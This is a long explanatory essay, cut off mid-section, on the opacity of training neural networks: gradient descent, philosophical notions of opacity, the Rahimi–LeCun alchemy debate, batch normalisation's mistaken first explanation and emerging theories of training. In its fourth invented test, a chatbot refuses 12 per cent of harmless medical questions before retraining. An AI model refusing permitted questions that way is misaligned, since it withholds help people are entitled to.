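# Will building machine learning models become understood engineering?

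## How a model is built and what is opaque about it

In machine learning, a program acquires its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by hand. The most capable machine learning systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the function does roughly what its builders want. The language models behind chatbots are neural networks.

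A structural engineer can calculate how far a beam will sag before it is built, and can usually find out which part gave way after a collapse. Someone training a neural network often tries several settings and keeps the best. They cannot say beforehand what a change will do, and often cannot say afterwards why it worked. This inability is the opacity of construction, and people in the field disagree about its future. Some hold that working methods need not wait for theory, some think a scientific theory of training is now emerging, and some think part of the opacity is permanent. Judging between these views requires knowing what builders choose, what they fail to see, and how their work would change if they saw more.

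### The parts of a training system

Stein and Raidl (2026) describe the standard case, a neural network, in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. A network consists of many small units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function called the activation function. The architecture fixes the number of neurons, their connections and their activation function, but not the weights. An architecture therefore defines a family of functions, and training selects one of them.

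The data are the examples the network learns from. In supervised learning, the case that Stein and Raidl treat, each example pairs an input with the right answer, such as a picture of an animal with the animal's name. Nobody has to write the answers for a language model separately, because in any text the next word serves as the label for the words before it. Builders used to do more at this stage. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives the example of psychiatry, where a specialist would pick out meaningful quantities such as cortical thickness from brain scans and use them as the model's inputs. Many networks now compute their own intermediate quantities from the raw pixels, which saves labour but also means that no person chose those quantities.

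Builders next choose an objective in the form of a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. A common choice is the squared difference between the two. Builders then train the network to lower the average loss on the training examples. But they want good answers on examples not used in training, so they set aside a separate test set and check the finished function on it.

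The learning rule connects all of this. Nearly all networks learn by some variant of gradient descent. In its simplest form, with one example per step, the update for a single weight is

$$w_i^{(n+1)} = w_i^{(n)} - \epsilon \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(w^{(n)}, x, y)}{\partial w_i}$$

Here $w_i^{(n)}$ is the value of weight $i$ after $n$ steps, and $w^{(n)}$ is all the weights at that step. The input is $x$, the right answer is $y$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. The fraction is the slope of the loss with respect to that one weight, or how fast the loss would rise if the weight grew slightly and everything else stayed fixed. The gradient is the list of these slopes for all the weights. The minus sign makes each weight move in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate $\epsilon$ sets how far it moves.

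A network with a single weight shows what complete understanding of this rule would look like. Suppose the output is $w \times x$, the loss is the squared error, and the only example is $x = 2$, $y = 6$, so the ideal weight is 3. At a starting weight of $w = 1$, the output is 2, the error is 4, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight moves to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. With a learning rate of 0.3, the weight jumps to 5.8, well past 3, and the loss rises to 31.36. Each step multiplies the error by $1 - 8\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the learning rate, so training converges when $\epsilon$ is below 0.25 and diverges when it is above. The builder can therefore calculate the safe range before training and explain exactly why a bad choice failed.

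In a real network, the slope for each weight depends on the current values of all the others, so every update changes the slopes for the next one. The builder still has to choose the hyperparameters, the settings that the network does not learn. These include the learning rate, the batch size (how many examples go into one step), the rule for drawing the initial weights, and the architecture itself. According to Stein and Raidl, modellers often have to guess a good setting first and then improve it by trial and error. If the test results are disappointing, they change the settings and train again.

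### Small runs, ablations and the two stages of training

Trial and error is expensive when a single trial occupies thousands of processors for weeks, so builders make many decisions using proxy runs, which are small training runs whose results guide the setup of the large one. For example, a team might compare ten data mixtures on a model a hundredth of the final size and use the best one in the large run. This works only if the mixtures rank the same at both sizes, which the team can test directly only by doing the large runs it wanted to avoid.

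The other everyday tool is the ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one ingredient to find out what it contributes. If the loss gets worse without a certain normalisation step, this shows that the step helped, but not how. The result also holds only for the recipe tested, because two ingredients can each look dispensable while the other is present, and removing both can ruin the run. Testing every combination of 20 yes-or-no choices would take 1,048,576 runs, while changing one choice at a time takes 21, counting the unchanged run, but misses the interactions between choices.

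Large language models are trained in two stages. In the first, a long stage called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous general collection. In post-training, builders then shape how the model behaves, either by showing it examples of good answers or by scoring the answers it produces and adjusting its weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. With scoring, the model learns from its own answers, so the training data change as the weights change. The effect of a choice made in pretraining may also not appear until after post-training, weeks later and mixed with the effects of other choices.

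### What full access leaves unexplained

The learning rule is a line of arithmetic, the code is on disk, and a team with enough storage could save every weight and every gradient at every step. Stein and Raidl argue that anyone who has the learning algorithm, hyperparameters, training data and source code has a complete representation of the learning process. Scientists who study weather or animal populations have nothing like it, since they must measure their system imprecisely from outside and work out equations that may be wrong.

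Yet a builder can have a complete record of a training run without understanding its result. Stein and Raidl cite a 2015 experiment by He and colleagues on an image-classification task. The researchers drew a network's initial weights from a bell curve and compared two versions of the curve that differed in a single parameter. The network learned with one version but failed to converge with the other. Someone with a complete log of the failed run could reproduce it exactly and still be unable to say what was wrong with the choice or which later choices would also fail.

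Such a person lacks pragmatic understanding, a notion that Stein and Raidl take from the philosopher Johannes Lenhard. A scientist has it when she can recognise the characteristic consequences of a set-up without calculating them exactly, and can intervene to get the behaviour she wants. She can do both with the one-weight network above. Stein and Raidl say that before training a realistic network, it is typically very hard to predict even roughly what an initialisation will do. If running the procedure is the only way to find out what it does, having its full description doesn't help anyone predict the result.

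Some philosophers would resist calling the training process opaque at all. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, hold that the procedure for training a network is transparent and that opacity begins with the trained product. Their evidence is hard to dispute: anyone can look up how the errors travel back through the network and change the weights, and students in a first course often program it themselves. But that shows that people know the rule. It does not show that they know what the rule will bring about when a billion weights follow it at once, and a builder deciding between two learning rates needs the second kind of knowledge. (Knowing the rules of chess is a similar sort of transparency, and about as much help in choosing a move.)

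Even where theory gives a clear warning, it doesn't fully explain how networks train. In the one-weight example, a learning rate above 0.25 makes training fail. For larger systems, the textbook version of that limit depends on how sharply the loss curves. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues reported that gradient descent on neural networks typically operates at about this limit, called the edge of stability, and that the loss still falls over the long run. Stein and Raidl list this among several phenomena that researchers have been working hard to explain. Another is benign overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples perfectly, including the noise, and still does well on new ones.

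### Learning opacity, prediction opacity and secrecy

The philosophical discussion of opacity began with computer simulations. Its usual starting point is a definition from Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), which Creel quotes and discusses in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. Because opacity is relative to a person and a time, it can shrink as people learn more. Humphreys also has a stronger notion, which Ratti sets out. A process is essentially opaque to a knower whose nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all those elements. Much of the disagreement about the future of model building is about which of these two notions fits training.

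Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person knows about a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing how the program actually ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. She adds that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that is learned. This resolves much of the apparent disagreement between Duede and Davey on one side and Stein and Raidl on the other, since the learning algorithm is transparent but the learned one usually is not. But structural transparency, in Creel's sense, requires understanding how the code produces the program's result, which takes more than reading the code. By that standard even the training program is only partly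 transparent, because its result is a trained network and nobody can explain in much detail how the code led to that particular network.

The distinction that matters most for builders is the one Stein and Raidl draw between learning opacity and prediction opacity. Learning opacity means that we don't understand how the weights change during training or the phenomena that result. Prediction opacity means that we don't understand why the trained network gives the outputs it does. For example, a medical classifier may sort scans into cancer and no cancer with high accuracy while relying on non-medical information that someone accidentally left in the image, a type of error that Ratti describes.

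Other philosophers have drawn similar distinctions under other names. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes several. One is between opacity about how a network learns and opacity about what it learns. Another is between opacity about why its parameters have the values they do and opacity about why an input yields a certain output. The paper also reports a debate over which features of a network cause which kind of opacity. Either kind can occur without the other. A decision tree with a million branches, computed from plain counts over the whole dataset, is too large for a reader to follow in full, though its construction is well understood. In a network with two weights, anyone can follow the arithmetic from input to output, but the values of the weights can be hard to explain, because each depends on every training example and on the order in which the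 examples happened to arrive.

Models can also be opaque because a company or state keeps them secret. Doboszewski and Elder cite a classification by Jenna Burrell that lists such secrecy alongside technical illiteracy and scale as sources of opacity. Their example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Outsiders cannot inspect it, but its documentation indicates that the model is simple enough to understand. Publishing the code would remove this kind of opacity, so Creel sets it aside and considers only opacity that affects skilled and knowledgeable makers and users. The same restriction suits the question of how models are built, but companies that keep their recipes private also withhold much of the evidence about how well they understand them.

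The opacity of construction is mainly learning opacity as it appears to someone who has to decide how to build a model. It covers more than learning opacity because it includes the whole recipe, from the choice of data to the last stage of post-training, though a builder doesn't need to know the path of each weight. It also overlaps with prediction opacity. Explaining why a change in the data made a model better at arithmetic may require knowing what the trained network does when it adds, so research into the internal parts of networks could help builders. The closest description in the philosophical sources is about climate models. Doboszewski and Elder quote Eric Winsberg's remark that the people who make such models do not always fully understand which features account for the models' successes and failures.

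People can still rely on opaque models. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) contrasts philosophers' pessimism with the many scientific breakthroughs that such models have helped produce. Doboszewski and Elder argue that when other methods supply independent checks, scientists can establish that a tool is reliable without examining its inner workings. That is a good answer for a user deciding whether to trust a finished model, but a builder has to choose a learning rate for the next run before there is a finished model to check.

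### Four tests of declining opacity

If builders are coming to understand their work, their practice should be changing in ways an observer could notice. Four such changes can serve as tests. The examples below are invented.

Suppose a team wants to double the batch size for a new language model. Before the run, someone writes down that the final loss will be 2.31, give or take 0.01, and that training will stay stable. One correct forecast is weak evidence, but if forecasts about this and other kinds of decision keep coming true, the team passes the first test, which is predicting outcomes before the run. It also matters what the team forecasts, since it might get the loss right and have no idea whether the model will be able to do long division. And a prediction may come from a curve fitted to earlier results, in which case the team knows what will happen without knowing why.

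The second test is the number of trials needed to get a good result. Last year the team needed sixty proxy runs to find a good learning rate for a wider network; this year it finds an equally good one in eight. The drop may reflect progress, but trials can also fall because each has become too expensive or because the team now copies a default from somebody else. They can rise because computing got cheaper and the team puts less thought into choosing what to run. A fair comparison holds the quality of the result fixed and counts every run, including those launched by other people or by a search program.

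The third test is whether a team can trace a failure to its cause. Suppose the loss suddenly jumps forty thousand steps into a training run. The team goes back to a saved copy of the model and skips the next few hundred batches of data, and the jump does not return. The run can continue, but nobody has learned what caused the jump. Creel, following work by Lenhard and Winsberg on climate models, discusses local fixes like this, made without theoretical motivation, as "kludges" and notes that they make a system harder to understand as they accumulate. To trace the failure to its cause, the team would have to find, say, a corrupted file in the skipped batches, put the batches back and see the jump return, then remove only that file and see training go smoothly. Ratti sets a similar "tracing" condition for control over a scientific method, which requires that at least one scientist be able to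 tell, by the standards of the discipline, how an outcome came about.

The fourth is whether builders can change one property without side effects. The team's chatbot refuses 12 per cent of harmless medical questions. The team adds five thousand post-training examples, and the rate falls to 3 per cent. It then has to check whether the chatbot has also become more likely to answer dangerous questions, worse at arithmetic or twice as long-winded. If many such checks found no side effects, that would mean the builders can change one property alone, though they could never be certain, because they can find side effects only where they measure.

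A field could pass some of these tests and fail others. Tracing causes and making isolated changes seem to be better signs of understanding, because a team can improve its forecasts by fitting curves to many past runs, and run fewer trials by reusing settings that happened to work, without understanding much more than before.

### Fixed methods and the newest methods

For all four tests, we also need to specify which methods they apply to. In the 2015 experiment on initial weights, for example, Kaiming He and colleagues worked out why one network stalled. Their networks used an activation function that passes positive numbers on and blocks negative ones, so with the older initialisation rule the signal's variance, a measure of spread, fell by about half at each layer. After thirty layers, roughly a billionth remained. Doubling the variance of the initial weights corrected this. The result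 replaced a guess with a formula for that activation function in that sort of network.

Eleven years later Stein and Raidl still describe the choice of initial weights as often a matter of guessing. This need not contradict the formula, which applies to a particular design; each new architecture or learning rule can bring choices that the old analysis never covered. Suppose theory explains three of the ten choices in a standard recipe, and two years later it explains six. If the leading teams have meanwhile moved to a recipe with twenty-five choices, of which theory explains only the same six, the share of their choices that it explains has fallen from 30 per cent to 24.

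Understanding of a fixed method can therefore grow while understanding of the methods in current use declines, and someone who is right about the first can be badly wrong about the second. Research tends to favour fixed methods, understandably, because a small network trained by plain gradient descent stays unchanged long enough for someone to analyse it. The results are evidence about that network and that training rule. A team about to post-train a large model by reward, with a recipe a few months old, would have to find out separately whether those results help.

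## The view that working methods come first and theory can wait

A team that needs a training recipe this month can't wait for somebody to analyse it. Many researchers think inventors should find out what works and other people should explain it later, because a field that insisted on explanations first would get less done. The best-known argument about this view took place in December 2017 at NIPS, a large annual machine learning conference.

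### Alchemy or engineering

When Ali Rahimi of Google and his co-author Benjamin Recht won the conference's Test of Time award, Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. Synced's news report on the dispute, *LeCun vs Rahimi*, describes the comparison. Alchemists had real successes, including metallurgy, glass-making and some medicines, but they also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and scientists later had to dismantle their theories. Rahimi said that systems that govern healthcare and influence elections should rest on verifiable knowledge.

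Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and wrong. He wrote that engineers have nearly always built things before anyone had a theory of them, citing steam engines and aeroplanes. He explained that theorists like simple phenomena and will not take on a complicated one until it has practical importance. If he is right, theorists will study a method because it works, so it is a mistake to ask for the theory first.

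Rahimi replied six hours later in *Response to Yann LeCun*. He wrote that the problem was one of teaching and that mathematics for its own sake would not help. He wanted experiments and theorems simple enough for people to explain to each other. He suggested that LeCun had probably become so good at building deep networks by running more experiments than almost anyone else, and that newcomers without that experience saw only magic. He agreed that alchemical approaches were important because they speed researchers up and fix immediate problems.

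Rahimi and Recht then clarified the speech in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). By rigour they mainly meant better experiments, like the controlled ones physicists run, and they did not want anyone to invent more slowly. They also corrected one of the speech's three examples of unstable training, because a colleague had since found its cause. A change in how the software rounded numbers had turned a setting of 0.999 into exactly 1 in Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, and the program was dividing by zero. The correction weakened their evidence, but tracing a mysterious failure to its cause was also a small example of the work they were asking for.

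The two sides agreed on more than the word "alchemy" suggests. *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), an essay from the same month, argued that LeCun had rebutted points Rahimi never made, but had also said useful things about the separate roles of tricks, evidence and theory. The two sides did disagree about whether the gap between practice and explanation was anyone's fault. Rahimi and Recht regarded "because it worked" as a justification of last resort. LeCun saw the gap as a normal stage, and thought that criticising the field for it was like criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not also being one of the physicists who explained it.

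They also disagreed about what there was to find. According to Synced, LeCun accepted the point about teaching but doubted that simple theorems specific to neural networks exist. He compared the situation to the three-body problem, the motion of three masses under each other's gravity, for which physicists have no general formula. The comparison is a good reason not to expect a formula for training, but it doesn't justify giving up on simple experiments, because astronomers understand a great deal about orbits through approximation and simulation.

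### What waiting for theory would cost

LeCun argued mainly from history, writing that machine learning researchers abandoned neural networks for over ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, because nobody could prove that training would converge. A neural network's loss is non-convex, which means it can have many separate valleys. Researchers preferred methods with a convex loss, which is shaped like a single bowl, so going downhill always leads towards the lowest point. LeCun compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

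He was on the losing side for those ten years, which may color his account, and there may have been other reasons for the neglect. For example, neural networks improve with more computation, and much less was available then. But if his account is even partly right, a preference for methods with proofs delayed the most successful methods the field has had.

*Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a blog post by a theoretical computer scientist, grants that LeCun is right in one sense, but defends the streetlight by arguing that someone who wants to understand the terrain, rather than find keys, does well to start where the light is good and extend it from there. This fairly describes why theorists study small networks. But people who build models have a practical goal, and may need working methods before theory can explain them.

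*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives the view a longer history. Rich Sutton, a researcher in reinforcement learning (learning from reward), describes several fields in which programs built on human knowledge lost to general methods that used more computation. In 1997 a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton writes that each time, the built-in knowledge helped at first, then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search and learning.

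The methods that lost in Sutton's examples relied on knowledge of chess or speech, whereas Rahimi wanted a theory of learning, so the examples don't show that such a theory would be useless. If builders knew how the learning rate should change as a network grows, they would make better use of the available computation, which is what Sutton recommends. His essay is more discouraging about prediction opacity, because he calls the contents of minds irredeemably complex and advises people to stop looking for simple ways to think about them.

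In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the Stanford statistician David Donoho explains, as LeCun and Sutton do not, how a field can improve its methods so quickly without knowing why they work. He credits three practices: researchers share their data, share code that others can run at once, and compete on challenges with a fixed task, a numerical score and a public ranking. Suppose a team in one country improves the score on an image task. A researcher elsewhere can start running the same experiment within minutes, change one thing, and publish the result if the score goes up. She can see what the first team did from the code, and she doesn't need to know why it helped.

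Donoho thinks these practices matter more than the methods themselves. If researchers had put the same money and effort into some other family of methods, he writes, those methods would have improved similarly. He adds that a more mathematically coherent and explainable architecture could have matched the network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest and started the boom in deep learning. Nobody can test this directly, but if he is right, staying with methods that people understood might have held the field back less than LeCun supposes.

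Donoho also writes that in earlier decades, a challenge built around a dataset could simply ask people to understand the data. From the mid-1980s, organisers of challenges in language processing and biometrics, many of them funded by the Pentagon, began to score entries automatically by a metric fixed in advance. In his account, this sped up progress by making it easy to measure and build on, but contestants no longer won anything for understanding the data better unless they also scored higher.

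### What a better score shows

A new method can beat an old one because it is better, because its inventors tuned it more carefully, or by luck. Suppose two methods are equally good and their scores vary at random with the settings. If a team tries its own method with 50 settings and the rival method with 5, and reports the best score for each, its own method will come out ahead about 91 per cent of the time. (The highest of the 55 scores is equally likely to be any of them, and 50 belong to the team's method.)

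Published papers have sometimes credited improvements to the wrong cause. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes a study by Melis and colleagues of networks that process language. A series of papers had credited their improvements to complicated new architectures, but the gains came from better hyperparameter tuning. With equal tuning, the LSTM, a design hardly changed since 1997, performed best. *Show Your Work* (2019) cites several other re-examinations in which supposedly state-of-the-art methods were not clearly better than their competitors, or even than simple baselines. Results also depend on the choice of benchmark. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that many factors besides an algorithm's merit can make it look superior, and examines the social pressures that make some benchmarks standard.

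Donoho concedes that a winning method may be a set of random tweaks that won by chance. He relies on researchers to catch such cases by rerunning and criticising each other's work. Lipton and Steinhardt report a bolder defence from readers of their drafts, who suggested that research may progress faster when it is noisy. The analogy is with gradient descent, which usually reaches a good answer sooner when it estimates each step from a few examples than when it computes the step exactly from all of them. Lipton and Steinhardt give the example of the paper behind the winning entry of 2012, which proposed several techniques without ablations. Some of the techniques later proved unnecessary, but the improvement was so large and the experiments took so much computation that waiting for the ablations might not have been worthwhile.

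That defence is convincing for a result of that size, but less so for a gain of half a point, which tuning or luck could fully explain. Lipton and Steinhardt reply that ablations and careful writing often take only a few extra days, and that many of the papers behind deep learning's success were careful studies, for example of how different activation functions behave. They also cite a 2009 review of research on search engines and similar systems, which found that researchers kept comparing new methods with the same weak baselines and that a long series of reported improvements had added up to little. Such errors get corrected only if somebody reruns the old method properly, as Melis and colleagues did.

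### Batch normalisation and its first explanation

The view also implies that a method can succeed while people are wrong about why it works. Batch normalisation is the best test of this, because it became a standard part of neural networks and researchers later tested the original explanation directly.

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, start from the weighted sum that a neuron computes for each example in a batch. Their method takes one neuron's sums across the batch, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. It then multiplies the results by one learned number and adds another, so that training can restore a different scale where that helps:

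$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}}, \qquad y_i = \gamma \hat{x}_i + \beta$$

Here $x_i$ is the sum for example $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance over the batch, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned numbers, and $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For a batch of four examples with sums 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean and variance are both 5, so the normalised values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If all the neuron's weights double, the sums become 4, 8, 12 and 16, but the normalised values stay the same. After training, the network uses fixed averages instead of batch statistics, so that its output for one input doesn't depend on the others.

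Batch normalisation alone cut the number of training steps an image classifier needed to reach 72.2 per cent accuracy from 31.0 million to 13.3 million. The number fell to 2.1 million when Ioffe and Szegedy also raised the learning rate fivefold and made six other changes. Without batch normalisation, the same increase in the learning rate made the weights grow until they overflowed the computer's number format.

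Ioffe and Szegedy explained this by what they called internal covariate shift. When the weights of the early layers change, so do the inputs to the later layers, which have to keep adapting. Normalisation would steady those inputs. As evidence, they trained a small network to recognise digits and plotted the inputs to one typical neuron, which were much more stable with normalisation than without. The network with normalisation was also more accurate. But they had added the whole method at once, so the comparison could not separate the effect of steadier inputs from the method's other effects.

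The explanation spread with the method anyway. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that the 2015 paper never specified how to measure the shift, and they quote a later paper that called the problem "well-known".

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues at MIT tested whether batch normalisation helps by keeping the inputs to each layer stable. They trained an image classifier in three versions: without batch normalisation, with it, and with it followed by random noise. The noise shifted and stretched each neuron's values by amounts that changed at every step, which made the inputs to later layers less stable than in the network without normalisation. The noisy version still trained almost as well as the version with ordinary batch normalisation and much better than the plain one, although it should have done worst if stability were what helped.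 Adding the same noise to the plain network stopped it from training at all.

Santurkar and colleagues also tested a broader definition of the shift, since a defender could say that it lies in something other than the mean and variance of the inputs. They computed a layer's gradient, updated all the layers before it, and computed the gradient again. The difference measured how much those updates had changed the layer's optimisation problem. Networks with batch normalisation often showed more of this shift than those without. In a 25-layer network with no activation functions, there was almost no shift without batch normalisation. With it, the two gradients were nearly unrelated, but the network learned far better.

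Their own explanation is that batch normalisation makes the loss landscape smoother. The gradient at one point then stays reliable further away, so training can take larger steps. They measured this along the path of training and proved bounds for adding normalisation to a single layer. The measurements are consistent with the higher learning rates that Ioffe and Szegedy had used. But this evidence is weaker than the evidence against the old explanation, because no experiment varied smoothness alone in the way that adding noise had varied stability.

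*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*, also from 2018, offers another explanation. It treats a neuron's weights as a vector and attributes the speed-up to separating the vector's length from its direction. Doubling the weights in the example above changed only the length, and the output stayed the same. The output therefore depends on the direction of the weights and on $\gamma$, which sets the scale, and training can adjust the two separately. This provably speeds up training on some simple problems. Both explanations could be true, but neither covers all of training for a full modern network.

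### What the wrong explanation cost

The mistaken explanation of batch normalisation did almost no harm to people who used the method. By 2018 batch normalisation was the default in most deep learning models, and they trained just as fast whatever their builders believed about why it worked. The explanation had even been useful, since it led Ioffe and Szegedy to the method. Adam, the optimiser from the rounding bug, has a similar history. Lipton and Steinhardt note that its inventors published it with a proof of convergence for convex problems. Other researchers later found the proof to be wrong, but Adam's strong results had never depended on it.

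The old explanation misdirected some of the search for better methods. Anyone who believed in internal covariate shift would look for techniques that held the inputs steady. *Normalization Propagation* (2016), for example, proposed a way to remove the shift without using batch statistics. The method was still useful because it avoided batch normalisation's failure on batches of one example. But Santurkar and colleagues tested other ways of normalising that made the inputs shift more than in a plain network, and these worked about as well as batch normalisation. One did better than batch normalisation in the network without activation functions. The old explanation gave researchers no reason to try these methods. Nobody seems to have measured how much effort went in the wrong direction between 2015 and 2018.

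Rahimi and Recht identified another problem with trial and error. Practitioners adjust their architectures until gradient descent or one of its variants can train them. A new optimiser that lowers the training loss faster may then do worse on new examples, because everything else was chosen to suit the old one. A practitioner who doesn't know why the components work together will have trouble telling a bad new component from a good one that needs the others to change.

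Batch normalisation also made training less sensitive to the learning rate and the initial weights, so builders needed fewer trials, even though the explanation accepted at the time was wrong.

### The dispute after large language models

The argument resumed in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. VentureBeat reported that Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who works on the ethics of machine learning, had called current AI alchemy, and that LeCun had afterwards defended deep learning again as engineering science. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, had also used the word "alchemy" that May, but not as an insult. He said his team had built "a process which builds the thing" and that people could study the mysterious result for years.

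Gilbert objected to LeCun's comparison with older engineering. An engineer can design a dam for a stream or a large river, he argued, because the same theory of how water behaves covers both, but language models had grown too large for anyone to know how to study them scientifically. The dam example favors his case, and LeCun could answer with the steam engine, which was built before the theory that explained it. But Gilbert's point about size matters to builders, who need to know whether what worked in a small model will work in a large one. Stein and Raidl, who complained about guesswork in 2026, are closer to Rahimi's view.

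Language models also weaken the best argument for letting theory wait. Donoho's account requires all three of his practices, and he warns that when contestants keep their methods secret, others learn who won but not how. In 2023 he already saw some large internet companies doing this. A company that keeps its methods private can still run its own experiments quickly, but outsiders cannot rerun them, remove a component to see its effect, or discover that a gain came from tuning. The study that overturned the first explanation of batch normalisation was possible because Ioffe and Szegedy had published the method in full.

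## The view that a scientific theory of training is emerging

While practitioners went ahead without a theory, theorists kept working on neural networks, and some now think they have the beginnings of a science. Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They concede at the start that builders still find their methods largely by trial and error, that theory plays little part in daily practice, and that the mysteries are arguably deeper than they were ten or twenty years ago.

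They expect research to lead to a mathematical theory that predicts important properties of training, such as how the loss falls and what a network's internal variables look like at the end. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with mechanics in physics, which describes how objects move under forces. In training, the weights move and the gradient acts as the force.

### Complexity without hidden information

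Stein and Raidl observed that a builder can have a complete record of a training run and still not understand it. Simon and colleagues find the same fact encouraging, because a researcher can change one thing, run the experiment again and check a prediction quickly. They see complexity as the obstacle, since the weights all affect each other, the outcome depends in subtle ways on the hyperparameters, and nobody has found a simple description of the data.

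Physicists faced a similar problem with gases. Nobody can follow every molecule in a litre of air, but its pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law because each reflects the combined behaviour of an enormous number of molecules. Simon and colleagues expect the quantities that obey laws in a neural network to be aggregates too, over many weights or many examples.

In 2020, Papyan and colleagues found a clear case of trained networks following a simple law. When a network has finished learning to sort pictures into classes, its last hidden layer responds in nearly the same way to every picture in a class. The average responses for the classes are also equally distant from one another, so three classes form an equilateral triangle. Theorists later showed that this arrangement minimises a common loss combined with a small penalty on large weights. As models grow, their loss also follows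 simple curves, known as scaling laws. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge that most aggregate quantities follow no simple law, so theorists have to search for the ones that do.

The paper cites five lines of work as evidence that the theory is coming. Theorists have solved some simplified networks exactly, found limits in which very large networks become simple, and found laws for some aggregate quantities. They have also begun to separate the effects of individual hyperparameters, and have found behaviour that recurs across very different networks. Several of its authors did parts of this work, so they know it well and also have a stake in it.

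### A network with an exact solution

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the training dynamics of a network with two layers of weights and no activation functions. This network can compute only linear functions, which a single layer could also compute, but two layers train differently because each multiplies the effect of the other.

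Saxe and colleagues split the relationship between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, each with a strength $s$. Take a table of living things and their properties. The pattern that separates animals from plants is strong, since it affects many properties of every entry. A pattern that separates two kinds of bird is weak. For each pattern, let $a$ be the size of the weights leading into the hidden layer and $b$ the size of the weights leading out. Their product $u = ab$ measures how much of the pattern the network has learned, and training should raise it to $s$. With small steps, gradient descent gives

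$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \tau \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab)$$

Here $t$ is time in training steps and $\tau$ is one divided by the learning rate. If $a$ and $b$ start out small and equal, they stay equal, and the two equations combine into one:

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s - u)$$

At the start the error $s - u$ is at its largest, but $u$ is tiny, so the network hardly learns. As $u$ grows, learning speeds up, and it slows again as $u$ approaches $s$. The network therefore goes through a long plateau followed by a rapid improvement. The time needed to get from $u_0$ to $u_f$ is

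$$t = \frac{\tau}{2s} \ln \frac{u_f\,(s - u_0)}{u_0\,(s - u_f)}$$

Suppose two patterns have strengths 4 and 1, and the network starts at $u_0 = 0.001$ for both. It has learned half of the strong pattern after about $1.04\tau$ and half of the weak one after about $3.45\tau$. With a learning rate of 0.001, these times are about 1,040 and 3,450 steps. When the network has learned 99 per cent of the strong pattern, it has learned only about 2 per cent of the weak one. Starting at 0.0001 instead would delay the strong pattern by $0.29\tau$ and the weak one by $1.15\tau$.

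Someone who builds this network can say before training how long each pattern will take to learn, why the loss will stall, and what smaller initial weights would do. But the solution relies on the simplifying assumptions that the inputs are uncorrelated and the layers start out aligned, which keep the patterns from interfering with each other.

To check how much these assumptions matter, Saxe and colleagues trained networks on 32 inputs, each with 1,000 properties that came from a branching tree. A linear network that started from small random weights followed the formula reasonably well, although its patterns could interfere with one another. A network with a curved activation function behaved similarly, but they warned that this similarity probably depends on the problem.

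The general behaviour carries over to real networks better than the exact times do. According to Simon and colleagues, nonlinear networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones. Linear networks have also suggested ways to build nonlinear ones. Saxe and colleagues found a way to choose random initial weights so that a linear network's learning time doesn't grow with its depth. With the right overall scale, these weights also help gradients pass intact through deep nonlinear networks. A review, *Neural networks* (2023), reports further cases in self-supervised learning, where a model learns from unlabelled data, in which choices that work well for deep linear models also work well for highly nonlinear ones.

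A linear network trained on uncorrelated inputs can learn only the correlations between inputs and outputs, so Saxe and colleagues could list the patterns it would learn and compute every $s$ from the data before training. Nobody can list the patterns a language model will learn from a trillion words of text.

### Networks of infinite width

Another way to simplify a network is to imagine it infinitely wide, with infinitely many neurons in each layer. Physicists derive the ideal gas law for an infinite number of particles, and it still describes a litre of air accurately. Theorists can similarly describe the neurons in a very wide network as a population, without tracking each one. They have found two infinite-width limits, and which one applies depends on how the network scales its output.

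Consider a network whose output adds up contributions from 10,000 neurons. At the start the contributions are random, each around 1 in size, and the positive and negative ones mostly cancel, leaving a sum of about 100, the square root of 10,000. Dividing the sum by 100 therefore gives an output of about 1, a sensible starting size. To raise the output by 1, training can move every contribution by 0.01 in the right direction, which adds 100 to the sum. Each neuron hardly changes, and in a wider network it would change even less.

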